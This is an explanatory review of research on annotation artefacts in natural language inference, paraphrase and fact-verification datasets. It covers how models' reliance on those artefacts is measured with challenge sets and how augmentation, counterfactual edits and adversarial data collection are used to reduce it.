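# Training language models not to rely on dataset artefacts: adversarial examples, example selection and robust losses

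## Annotation artefacts and how reliance on them is measured

Language models often learn a task from labelled examples, which are usually short texts written by paid crowdworkers. The way crowdworkers write leaves patterns in these texts. An annotation artefact is a pattern that predicts the label but isn't what the task is about. For example, if the examples labelled as contradictions often contain the word "nobody", a model can label many of them correctly from that word alone. It will then do well on test data from the same crowdworkers but may fail on text from other sources.

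Artefacts are one source of spurious correlations, which are links between an input feature and the label that hold in the training data but not in general. Training methods meant to make a model rely less on artefacts are usually called debiasing. "Bias" here means a strategy of predicting from artefacts alone, not prejudice, unless the text says otherwise.

### One premise, three hypotheses

Much of the research concerns natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical example. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." It entails the hypothesis that there are at least three people on the dock, contradicts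 the hypothesis that the woman is not taking money for any of her sticks, and is neutral towards the hypothesis that she is selling them to help provide for her family.

Two large datasets dominate. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has 550,152 training pairs and 10,000 each for development and testing. Its premises are captions of Flickr photographs, but the paper did not use the photographs themselves. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MultiNLI, or MNLI, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has 433,000 examples from ten genres of written and spoken English. Only five genres have training data, so MNLI has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the rest (*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, 2017).

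For both datasets, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote new hypotheses to fit given labels, and they developed shortcuts for doing so. For entailment, they made the premise vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "at least". For neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose or an adjective. For contradictions, they added a negation or said that the person in the picture was asleep. Cats also appear in contradictions, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. The instructions may have encouraged these patterns. SNLI's guidelines used a premise about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the model entailment, and both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of entailment in SNLI. Length is also related to the label, as half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral.

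### Predicting the label without the premise

In 2018 two groups measured how much these habits reveal about the label by training a classifier on the hypothesis alone. If the task requires comparing the two sentences, such a classifier should do no better than one that always picks the most common label.

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier based only on which words and word pairs occur. It classified 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, against a baseline of about 35% on both. Accuracy was only slightly lower on the mismatched set, even though its genres were new to the classifier, because the artefacts come from the writing procedure, which was the same for both sets.

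Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural sentence encoder on ten datasets and got nearly the same results: 69.0% on SNLI, and 55.5% and 55.2% on MNLI's two development sets. To find the words responsible, they estimated the probability of a label $l$ given a word $w$ as

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

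With three balanced labels, an uninformative word would appear with each label about one third of the time. The proportion for contradiction was 1.00 for "nobody", over 52 occurrences, and 0.88 for "sleeping". Gururangan and colleagues point out that even the most informative words are not very frequent, so no single word accounts for the result. The classifier must be combining many weak clues, and deleting a short list of words would not fix the dataset.

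A high hypothesis-only score is also not always caused by an artefact. The classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. One of the six, which a program had generated from older annotations, was about the roles that people and things play in events. There the classifier could often tell from the noun whether something was "sentient", as an expert is and a campaign is not. A good model ought to have this kind of knowledge about the world.

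The hypothesis-only test misses one important pattern, word overlap, because detecting it requires comparing the hypothesis with the premise. Workers often made an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words that are in their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 cases in MNLI's training data that fit the rule "all words shared, therefore entailment" and 261 that break it. Cases that break the rule, where the artefact points to the wrong label, are called minority examples.

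### Why standard training picks the pattern up

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average cross-entropy over all $n$ training examples:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input, $y_i$ its correct label, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ the probability the model gives that label. The loss on an example is near zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Every example has the same weight, and the loss does not depend on how the model arrived at its answer.

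If neutral and contradiction are counted as one label, a model that gives entailment a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69 on MNLI's 2,419 word-sharing pairs. If the model learns only that shared words mean entailment, it can give entailment a probability of 89%, which is how often that rule holds. This lowers its loss on these pairs to 0.34 without learning any syntax that would show who did what to whom. Lowering the loss much further would require some syntax, but only 261 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, fewer than one in a thousand, call for it. Even if the model gave the right answer a probability of just 1% on all 261, they would add only about 0.003 to the average loss over the full training set.

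The order in which BERT learns examples fits this arithmetic. BERT is a Google model from 2018, pre-trained on a large body of general text. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tracked it during fine-tuning (further training on one task) on MNLI. Average accuracy on held-out data stopped rising around the fifth pass through the training set. Accuracy on non-entailment pairs with high word overlap kept rising until about the tenth, and the training loss on such pairs took more than fifteen passes to approach zero. Three or four passes are usually enough for ordinary test accuracy, so a practitioner who watches only that measure will stop training while the model still relies on the overlap rule.

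In-distribution accuracy cannot reveal that a model relies on an artefact, because the test data is drawn in the same way as the training data and the artefact predicts the label in both. Out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on data drawn differently, can reveal this reliance, particularly when the data is a challenge set, which is a test set built so that a known artefact no longer predicts the label.

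### Hard subsets

The easiest way to make a challenge set is to take a subset of an existing test set. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI and MNLI test sets into the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). They tested full NLI models, which see both sentences, on each part. The best model, DIIN, scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. It scored 64.1% on the hard part of matched MNLI.

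The hypothesis-only classifier would by definition score zero on the hard subset, so a model that scores 72.7% is plainly making substantial use of the premise. The hard subset still contains the familiar artefacts, but they tend to point to the wrong label. Some of its examples may also be difficult for other reasons, so the gap between easy and hard accuracy probably overstates how much a model relies on artefacts.

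### HANS, and what 50% means

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to catch models that use one of three rules of thumb about word overlap.

| Heuristic | The rule | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." |
| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." |
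| Constituent | The premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." |

For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. Half of the resulting 30,000 pairs are labelled entailment and the other half non-entailment.

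All three rules return "entailment" for every pair they apply to, and a model that follows the lexical overlap rule will give that answer throughout HANS. Since that is the correct answer for half of the pairs, the model will score exactly 50%. Random guessing would also score about 50%, so one has to check accuracy on each half separately to tell the two apart. BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI, got between 95% and 99% of the entailment pairs right and between 4% and 16% of the others, depending on the heuristic. It got none of the pairs right in which the subject and object had changed places.

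The overall score is the mean of the two halves, so it understates improvements on one half. A rise from 50% to 60% can mean that the model now gets right a fifth of the pairs it used to get wrong. The mean can also hide new mistakes on the entailment half. People do not show this imbalance between the halves. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, with nearly equal scores on both halves, and three annotators with training in linguistics averaged 97%.

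### PAWS and symmetric FEVER

The overlap pattern also exists in paraphrase identification, where a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard training set is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which has some 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. Few of its non-paraphrases share most of their words. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) added such pairs in *PAWS*, for example "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". A program swapped words within a sentence and kept the result if a language model rated it natural enough. Because swaps mostly produce non-paraphrases, they also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which mostly produces paraphrases. Five people judged each candidate pair. The full set has 108,463 pairs from Quora and Wikipedia.

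BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the Quora part of PAWS. Only 31.3% of the pairs in that part are paraphrases, so a model that labelled every pair a paraphrase would score about the same. Labelling no pair a paraphrase would score almost 69%, so a method could double BERT's score without teaching the model anything about word order. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), a study of debiasing, reports accuracy on paraphrases and non-paraphrases separately, which guards against this.

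FEVER is a fact verification dataset in which a model decides whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. Annotators made false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation, and 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training data are in refuted claims. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims without the evidence and got 61.7% accuracy, where a constant answer gives 33.3%. To check whether knowledge of the world could explain this, they tested a simpler claim-only model, which scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large corpus and 54.1% with random ones. Most of the advantage over a constant answer therefore seems to come from the phrasing of the claims.

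They also made a symmetric test set. For example, one original pair has the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor, with evidence that supports it. They wrote a second pair in which the claim and the evidence both describe him as American. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two more, in which the evidence refutes the claim. Each claim and each piece of evidence now appears once with each label, so a model that reads only the claim can do no better than 50%. They made 956 pairs from 239 originals. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on the supported and refuted pairs of FEVER's development set to 58.3% on the new pairs. The test set is small enough that a difference of a point or two between methods means little. Two versions of it are in circulation, and scores on one should not be compared with scores on the other.

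### Adversarial NLI

HANS, PAWS and symmetric FEVER each target a known artefact. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) instead let crowdworkers look for weaknesses of any kind. A worker received a passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis, and immediately saw a model's prediction. The worker kept trying until the model was wrong or the attempts ran out. Other people then checked that the intended label was correct. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and started again. The first round used BERT, and the second and third used a group of RoBERTa models (Facebook's successor to BERT, pre-trained on about ten times as much text). The three rounds produced 162,865 training examples and 3,200 test examples. Some workers' examples went only into the test sets, so that a model could not score higher by learning their style.

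The Adversarial NLI test sets contain only examples that fooled the model used in that round. The first-round BERT model therefore scores 0% on its own round, and RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scores 31.1% overall, slightly below the 33% expected from random guessing. Such a low score reflects how the researchers chose the examples as much as the model's ability. Because the test sets do not target a single artefact, a higher score does not show which weakness a model has overcome.

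### Worst-group accuracy

Another way to measure reliance needs no new examples. Divide the existing test data into groups by label and artefact, compute the accuracy on each, and report the lowest:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \text{accuracy}(g)$$

The usual language dataset for this is the version of CivilComments in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts between training and test data. It contains 450,000 comments on online articles, and the task is to classify each one as toxic or not. Classifiers tend to treat the mere mention of certain identities as a sign of toxicity, so the spurious correlation is also a social bias. Combining eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White) with the two labels gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. The groups are split by label because otherwise a model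 that wrongly flags harmless comments about one identity and misses toxic comments about another could have the same accuracy on both.

With standard training, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had an average accuracy of 92.2% but only 56.0% on its worst group. Identity words do not explain all of that gap. Accuracy was also low, at 57.4%, on toxic comments that mention other religions. The errors there were failures to flag toxic comments, the opposite of what would be expected if the model treated identity words as signs of toxicity. Toxic comments are rare in the data, and the model did worse on them generally. When the WILDS team only balanced toxic and non-toxic comments in training, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%. Some groups are also small, and annotators may disagree more about some groups than others.

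The measure is still in use. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) takes the minimum over the same 16 groups. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a small diagnostic model had its lowest accuracy, 44.0%, on harmless comments that mention Black people, as expected if the model treats such mentions as a sign of harm.

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" often causes confusion in this literature because it describes two different things. Adversarial examples are inputs made to fool a model, as in Adversarial NLI, or to exploit a known weakness of models, as in PAWS. Adversarial filtering removes from a dataset the examples that are easy for a model, on the theory that artefacts made them easy. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists it among the ways to keep artefacts out of a dataset. Filtering leaves less data to train on while writing new examples leaves more, and *Improving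 Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) prefers new examples for that reason.

Adversarial training of a representation leaves the dataset unchanged and adds a second network. This network learns to predict the label from the model's internal representation of, for example, the hypothesis alone, while the model learns to represent the hypothesis so that this prediction fails.

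### Where to intervene

Researchers disagree about what to change. Some would add examples, arguing that models follow artefacts because so little in the data contradicts them. McCoy and colleagues accordingly tried adding HANS-like pairs to MNLI. Others would select or reweight existing examples, as Schuster and colleagues did when they gave more weight to FEVER claims whose wording points to the wrong label. A third group would keep the data and change the loss. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), for instance, does this with the help of a bias-only model that sees only the claim. Tu and colleagues' results support the view that pre-training matters most, because a well pre-trained model can generalise from the few counterexamples in ordinary datasets.

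## Adding training examples that contradict the artefact

If a model follows an artefact because doing so lowers the loss, the most direct remedy is to add examples where following the artefact doesn't lower the loss. Adding about 1,900 pairs that break the word-overlap rule to MNLI would make such pairs as common as those that fit it. The rule alone would then do no better than chance on the pairs it applies to, and the model would have to use other features to tell them apart. This method requires no change to the loss or the model, and the new dataset can be reused with any later model.

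In an idealised case one can prove that this works. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, do so for a linear model, although they are critics of the approach in practice. Each input has robust features $x_r$, whose relation to the label holds everywhere, and spurious features $x_s$, whose relation to it can change at test time. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$, and in the training data the two kinds of feature have means $y\mu_r$ and $y\mu_s$. Nothing in these data distinguishes one kind from the other, so least-squares regression puts weight on both. Now suppose that an editor copies every example, moves the robust features to the mean of the opposite class, flips the label and leaves the spurious features alone. The spurious features are then unrelated to the label, and the solution becomes

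$$w = \left[\Sigma_r^{-1}\mu_r,\ 0\right]$$

where $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance matrix of the robust features. The weight on the spurious features is exactly zero, and nobody had to say what those features were.

### Fine-tuning on a sample of the challenge set

The easiest place to find contradicting examples is the challenge set itself. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed training on a small sample of these examples to diagnose why a model fails a challenge set. They first train the model on the original data and measure its accuracy on the original and challenge test sets. They then continue training on the challenge sample, stop when accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five passes, and measure both accuracies again.

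| Outcome | Original test set | Challenge test set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays high | Rises to nearly the same level | The original training data lacked variety |
| 2 | Unchanged | Unchanged | The model cannot learn this kind of example |
| 3 | Falls | May rise or not | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one has artefacts of its own |

"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" applied this method to "stress tests" that other researchers had made by altering MNLI examples. The negation test appends "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, and the word-overlap test appends "and true is true". Neither phrase changes the correct label. ESIM, an NLI model from before BERT, needed only 100 examples from each test to close over 90% of the gap between its accuracy on that test and on MNLI, and it kept its accuracy on MNLI (outcome 1). Fine-tuning on examples with misspelled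 words did little to improve accuracy on them (outcome 2), even for a version of ESIM that reads individual characters.

A test of numerical reasoning gave outcome 3. With 100 examples ESIM closed the whole gap, but its accuracy on MNLI fell substantially. ESIM probably didn't learn arithmetic from so few examples, and it could do well on the test without it. About 35% of the hypotheses in this test contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. Three simple rules are enough to get over 80% of the test right.

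Something similar happened in reading comprehension, on a challenge set that adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. After training on 400 examples, the BiDAF model closed more than 60% of the gap but became worse on ordinary passages, probably because it learned to ignore the last sentence. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) proposes changes to the method for question answering to address the concern that models overfit to artefacts of the challenge set. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), which concerns inference from tables, training on 100 to 300 counterfactual examples improved RoBERTa-large on other counterfactual examples but made it worse on the original test sets.

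Outcome 1 also does not guarantee that a model has learned the skill being tested. A model can pass the negation test by learning to ignore the phrase "and false is not true", which would not help it with "no" or "never" in an ordinary sentence.

### Generating examples from templates

Templates can supply as many examples as a researcher wants. The researcher chooses an artefact and writes a sentence pattern whose label is the same whatever words go into it. A program fills in the words, and the researcher adds the results to the training data. For instance, "The managers were advised by the athlete" does not entail "The managers advised the athlete", although the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. With fifty nouns and one verb, this pattern yields 2,450 pairs. A program can also apply a fixed rule to existing examples, as in the stress tests.

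A rule for generating training examples has to produce ones that contradict the artefact, not just ones that contain it. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Negation Artifacts using Data Augmentation*, Noghabaei (2025) used a program to insert "not" into SNLI hypotheses, so that "A dog is playing in the park" became "A dog is not playing in the park" and its label changed from entailment to contradiction. The new label is correct, but each such pair is another example of the artefact, in which "not" appears with the contradiction label. Accuracy on validation examples with negation rose from 78.2% to 88.9%, but the artefact probably holds in most of those examples too, so the rise is weak evidence that the model relies on it less.

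Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, tested whether what a model learns from examples generated by rules carries over to natural ones. The artefact was the link between the label "contradiction" and five words: "not", "no", "any", "never" and "anything". They added 500, 20,000 or 50,000 examples to MNLI, either synthetic ones with a meaningless phrase appended or repeats of MNLI's minority examples. They then evaluated the model on a stress test built like the synthetic examples and on a balanced set of unaltered MNLI pairs. The table gives accuracy on the hard part of each test set, where one of the five words appears but the label is not contradiction.

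| Training data | Stress test, hard part | Balanced set, hard part |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI only | 38.7% | 45.7% |
| + 500 synthetic | 65.8% | 45.7% |
| + 20,000 synthetic | 68.3% | 45.9% |
| + 50,000 synthetic | 68.4% | 47.1% |
| + 500 repeated | 40.2% | 46.3% |
| + 20,000 repeated | 40.2% | 49.0% |
| + 50,000 repeated | 42.1% | 47.9% |

Adding 500 synthetic examples raised accuracy on the matching test by 27 points but did not improve it on natural sentences. Adding 50,000 raised accuracy on natural sentences by only 1.4 points, less than the standard deviation between training runs (2.3 points). Repeating natural examples helped slightly more on natural sentences, but the model still got about half of the hard ones wrong. The model was a recurrent network without BERT-style pre-training, so a stronger model might have generalised better from the same data.

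What a model learns from one template can also fail to carry over to another. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019) reviews two experiments that trained models on some templates and tested them on others. In the experiment by Nie and others (separate from their work on Adversarial NLI), almost nothing transferred, and training on certain templates made the model less robust overall. McCoy and colleagues had mixed results with HANS, including some successful transfer.

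### Minimal edits that change the label

In counterfactual augmentation, people rather than programs write the new examples. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowdworkers to revise a text so that a different label applied, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. For NLI, workers kept the premise of an SNLI pair fixed and rewrote the hypothesis once for each of the other two labels. In a separate task, they rewrote the premise in the same way, with the hypothesis fixed. Three other workers checked the label of each new pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. Each original pair gained four variants, so about 1,670 original pairs became a training set of about 8,300.

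One of their pairs shows how this is supposed to work and how it can go wrong. The premise is "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise", and the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicts it. A worker changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses", which the premise entails. If the original were the only training example, every word in its hypothesis would perfectly predict contradiction. Adding just the edited version makes "man" and "glasses" appear once with each label, so they no longer predict either one. But the edit removed "no", so that word still appears only with contradiction.

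Editing the premise would have fixed this. If the premise became "An older man without glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise", it would entail the unchanged hypothesis, and "no" would appear once with each label.

| Word in the hypothesis | $p(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{word})$, original only | After editing the hypothesis | After editing the premise instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
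| glasses | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| no | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The full dataset, which contains both kinds of edit, makes the hypothesis less informative. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples scored 60.2% on the original test set. One trained on the same number of original and revised examples scored 44.0%, against 34.7% for always guessing the most common label. For BERT, which is given both sentences, the same change in training data raised accuracy on pairs with revised premises from 44.6% to 64.6%, but lowered it on ordinary SNLI pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%. BERT trained on all 500,000 or so SNLI examples reached only 54.3% on the pairs with revised premises.

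The same kind of worker wrote the revised test pairs under the same instructions, so these gains could partly reflect familiarity with how people make such edits. The results for sentiment analysis are more convincing because Kaushik and colleagues also tested on text from other sources. They trained BERT on 3,400 film reviews, either all original or half original and half revised. Including the revised reviews raised accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. In a simpler linear model, words such as "horror" and "romantic" stopped predicting the sentiment of a review. This happened without anyone listing the words as artefacts, because workers had left them in place when they changed a review's verdict.

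### When the edits are too narrow

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran the equivalent test for NLI in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 counterfactual examples, on equally large random samples of SNLI, and on the 1,700 unedited originals, with 20 runs per set, and tested the models on outside data from MNLI. Models trained on the counterfactual set did better than those trained on the originals alone, but no better than those trained on the same amount of ordinary SNLI. They did worse than both on the negation stress test, so adding the edited examples had made the model less robust to negation.

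Lack of variety is a plausible reason, since an edited sentence repeats most of the words of its source. The counterfactual set had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary sample. Huang and colleagues also see no obvious reason to collect edits as training data if editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one, as earlier work by Bowman and others suggests.

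Joshi and He trace the problem to an assumption in the proof above, that the editor changes all of the robust features. If the editor changes only some, the rest stay the same while the label flips, so the model cannot distinguish them from spurious features. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) illustrates this with a simple word-counting classifier. Its training data are "The book is good" (positive) and "The movie is boring" (negative). The edited versions are "The book is not good" (negative) and "The movie is fascinating" (positive). Each weight below is the share of positive sentences that contain the word minus the share of negative sentences that do.

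| | book | movie | good | boring | fascinating | not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| With edits | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The edits correctly remove the weight on "book" and "movie". They also remove the weight on "good", because the editor reversed the first review by adding "not" and left "good" in place. The classifier would now give "The meal is good" a score of zero. Joshi and He prove for their linear model that training with the edits is worse than training without them when the edited features carry too little of the real signal.

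They found the same effect in RoBERTa. They sorted the SNLI edits by type, such as inserting words or replacing a single word, and trained on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type. A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. But it did worse than the other model on edits that replaced a single word (67.8% against 75.2%) and on negation edits (55.0% against 69.3%). Mixing more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed raised accuracy on MNLI, which supports the view that variety is what matters. Collecting more edits did not help in the same way. Counterfactual data had an advantage over ordinary SNLI only below about 2,000 examples. RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MNLI when trained on the counterfactual dataset, compared with 73.8% for the same amount of ordinary data. For BERT, the two were about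 equal.

The pair about the man with glasses is typical. According to He, 52% of hypotheses with a negation word are labelled contradiction in the original examples, compared with 66% in the counterfactual data. Among hypotheses that share more than 90% of their words with the premise, the proportion labelled entailment rose from 66% to 77%. Workers who needed a contradiction used "not", just as the workers who wrote the original SNLI examples had. Accuracy on MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. These are natural sentences, so an odd test phrase cannot explain the fall.

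Better editing may not remove a further difficulty, which is that some features correlated with the label are also relevant to it. A model should ignore the name of a famous film, which may go with good reviews but has no bearing on whether a review is good. It has to take account of "not" and of word overlap, however, without treating either as decisive. He describes an experiment with RoBERTa-large in which the training examples all had high overlap and were balanced across the labels, so that overlap did not predict the label. The model's accuracy still changed on examples with low overlap, because balancing the data had not taught it the kinds of reasoning they call for, which it had rarely needed in training.

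### Language models as editors

Language models make it easy to control which part of an example changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) always edits the premise, which avoids the trouble with "no glasses". The method first finds word pairs that are frequent and closely tied to one label. The top pair for contradiction is "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times in SNLI, always with that label. GPT-5-mini then makes a small change to the premise so that the unchanged hypothesis gets a different label, and the method keeps the result only if two language-model judges approve. This produced 14,631 new premise-hypothesis pairs.

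Training only on the edited examples and their originals reduced SNLI accuracy from 89.4% to 84.1%, the third outcome in Liu and colleagues' scheme. Román Jaimes therefore mixed them with an equal number of ordinary SNLI examples, newly sampled for each pass through the data, and SNLI accuracy was then 88.4%. The share of test pairs in which the model got both the original and the edited version right rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, the same increase as without mixing.

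The mixing clearly prevents most of the damage to ordinary accuracy. How far the robustness extends is unknown, because the same procedure produced the 468 test pairs from the same kind of targeted phrase, and no test used an artefact that the method had not targeted. The procedure may also introduce a new artefact. It never edits a pair to make it neutral, so if GPT-5-mini's edits have a recognisable style, the model can use that style to infer that the label is entailment or contradiction.

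Other work tries to make the edits more varied. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely than a minimal edit allows, and in some settings the results were better training data than human edits. *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to break a text into short subject-predicate-object statements. It then compares which words are important to several classifiers trained on the original data. It treats words important to most of them as relevant to the label, and words important to only a few as probably spurious. The language model rewrites the statements that contain relevant words so that the label changes, keeps those with spurious words, and turns the result back into prose.

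Jin and colleagues tested BERT on Kaushik and colleagues' human edits. Accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.8% on SNLI and from 52.3% to 87.2% on film reviews. Kaushik and colleagues' own BERT, trained on 19,000 original reviews and no edits, got 88.3% of revised reviews right, which makes the second gain less impressive. Jin and colleagues also tested sentiment on outside data. The area under the ROC curve, on which random guessing scores 50%, rose from 63.2% to 83.2% on another set of film reviews and from 61.2% to 74.0% on Yelp. But AugGPT, which uses a language model to add variety without regard to artefacts, reached 83.0% and 71.6%, so most of the improvement seems to come from more varied text. For NLI, Jin and colleagues tested for known artefacts only with the human edits, not with HANS or the stress tests.

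The broadest NLI evidence is older. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, had the language model GPT-2 write entirely new examples and then removed those that supported an artefact. They listed the features to watch: single words and word pairs, the length of the hypothesis, its overlap with the premise, and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. For a feature $x$ that occurs in $n$ examples, a proportion $\hat{p}(l \mid x)$ of which have label $l$, they computed

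$$z^*(x,l) = \frac{\hat{p}(l \mid x) - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $p_0$ is 1/3, the proportion expected if the feature says nothing about the label. "Nobody", with 52 occurrences in Poliak and colleagues' count and all of them contradictions, would score about 10. A word seen three times, always with contradiction, would score only about 2.4. The program builds the dataset in batches, recalculates the scores each time, and rejects any new example that pairs a label with one of its highest-scoring features. Before the researchers also trained GPT-2 to avoid such examples, the filter rejected about 85% of what it wrote from SNLI. A language model trained on a dataset with artefacts reproduces them, so asking it for more data without a filter would make matters worse.

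Training BERT on a filtered version of MNLI plus the new examples raised its accuracy on HANS from 54.4% to 67.7%, and on the hard part of the matched MNLI test set from 75.9% to 79.2%. Accuracy on the whole matched test set fell by less than a point. The new training set was nearly twice as large as MNLI, which may account for some of the gain. Both challenge sets concern features on the list, but Wu and colleagues also used a wider collection of adversarial tests, on which average accuracy rose from 71.2% to 75.4%. The collection included two tests of logical inference, which the list does not cover. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 89.1% on one and hardly changed on the other. Accuracy on the collection's stress tests also stayed almost the same, going from 69.2% to 69.3%.

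The gains were smaller for stronger models. Adding filtered examples to the full MNLI training set raised RoBERTa-large's score on HANS from 75.7% to 78.7%, but raised its score on the hard part of matched MNLI by only a quarter of a point. After training on ordinary MNLI alone, RoBERTa-large already scored eight points higher on HANS than BERT's best result with the filtered data.

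## Adding training examples made to fool a model

Adversarial data collection does not require researchers to list artefacts first, whereas templates and filters deal only with listed ones. People write new examples while a trained model answers them, and they earn more when it gets one wrong. If the model labels hypotheses containing "nobody" as contradictions, some worker will probably notice and write an entailed hypothesis that contains the word. Researchers can then add this minority example to the training data. Counterfactual edits need no list either, but the people who make them do not see which patterns a model relies on.

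### Checking that the model is wrong

For Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues paid workers a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled the model, provided that other people confirmed the label. Two people checked each hypothesis, and a third decided if they disagreed. Without this check, workers could most easily have earned the bonus by writing hypotheses that didn't fit their labels. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of hypotheses, and the checkers confirmed model errors on 18.3% of hypotheses, or about 62% of the disagreements. In later rounds they confirmed about half of the disagreements, so doubtful labels made up a larger share of the apparent errors as the model improved.

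Researchers can keep the same model throughout (static collection) or retrain it after each round on the examples workers have written so far (dynamic collection). With a static model, a worker who finds one weakness can exploit it repeatedly. Retraining should repair that weakness and force workers to look for another, which seems to have happened in Adversarial NLI. On Wikipedia passages, the confirmed error rate fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 6.9% in the third, and the average time per confirmed error rose from about 200 to 340 seconds.

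### Gains on adversarial test sets

RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER scored 32.8% on the Adversarial NLI test sets. Adding the adversarial training data raised this to 53.7% and changed accuracy on SNLI and MNLI by less than half a point. To check that the gain did not come only from more data, Nie and colleagues replaced part of SNLI and MNLI with the same number of adversarial examples. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 73.3% on the first round's development set, from 24.8% to 42.4% on the second's and from 31.1% to 40.5% on the third's, with no loss on SNLI or MNLI. Most of the added training examples were workers' unsuccessful attempts to fool the model.

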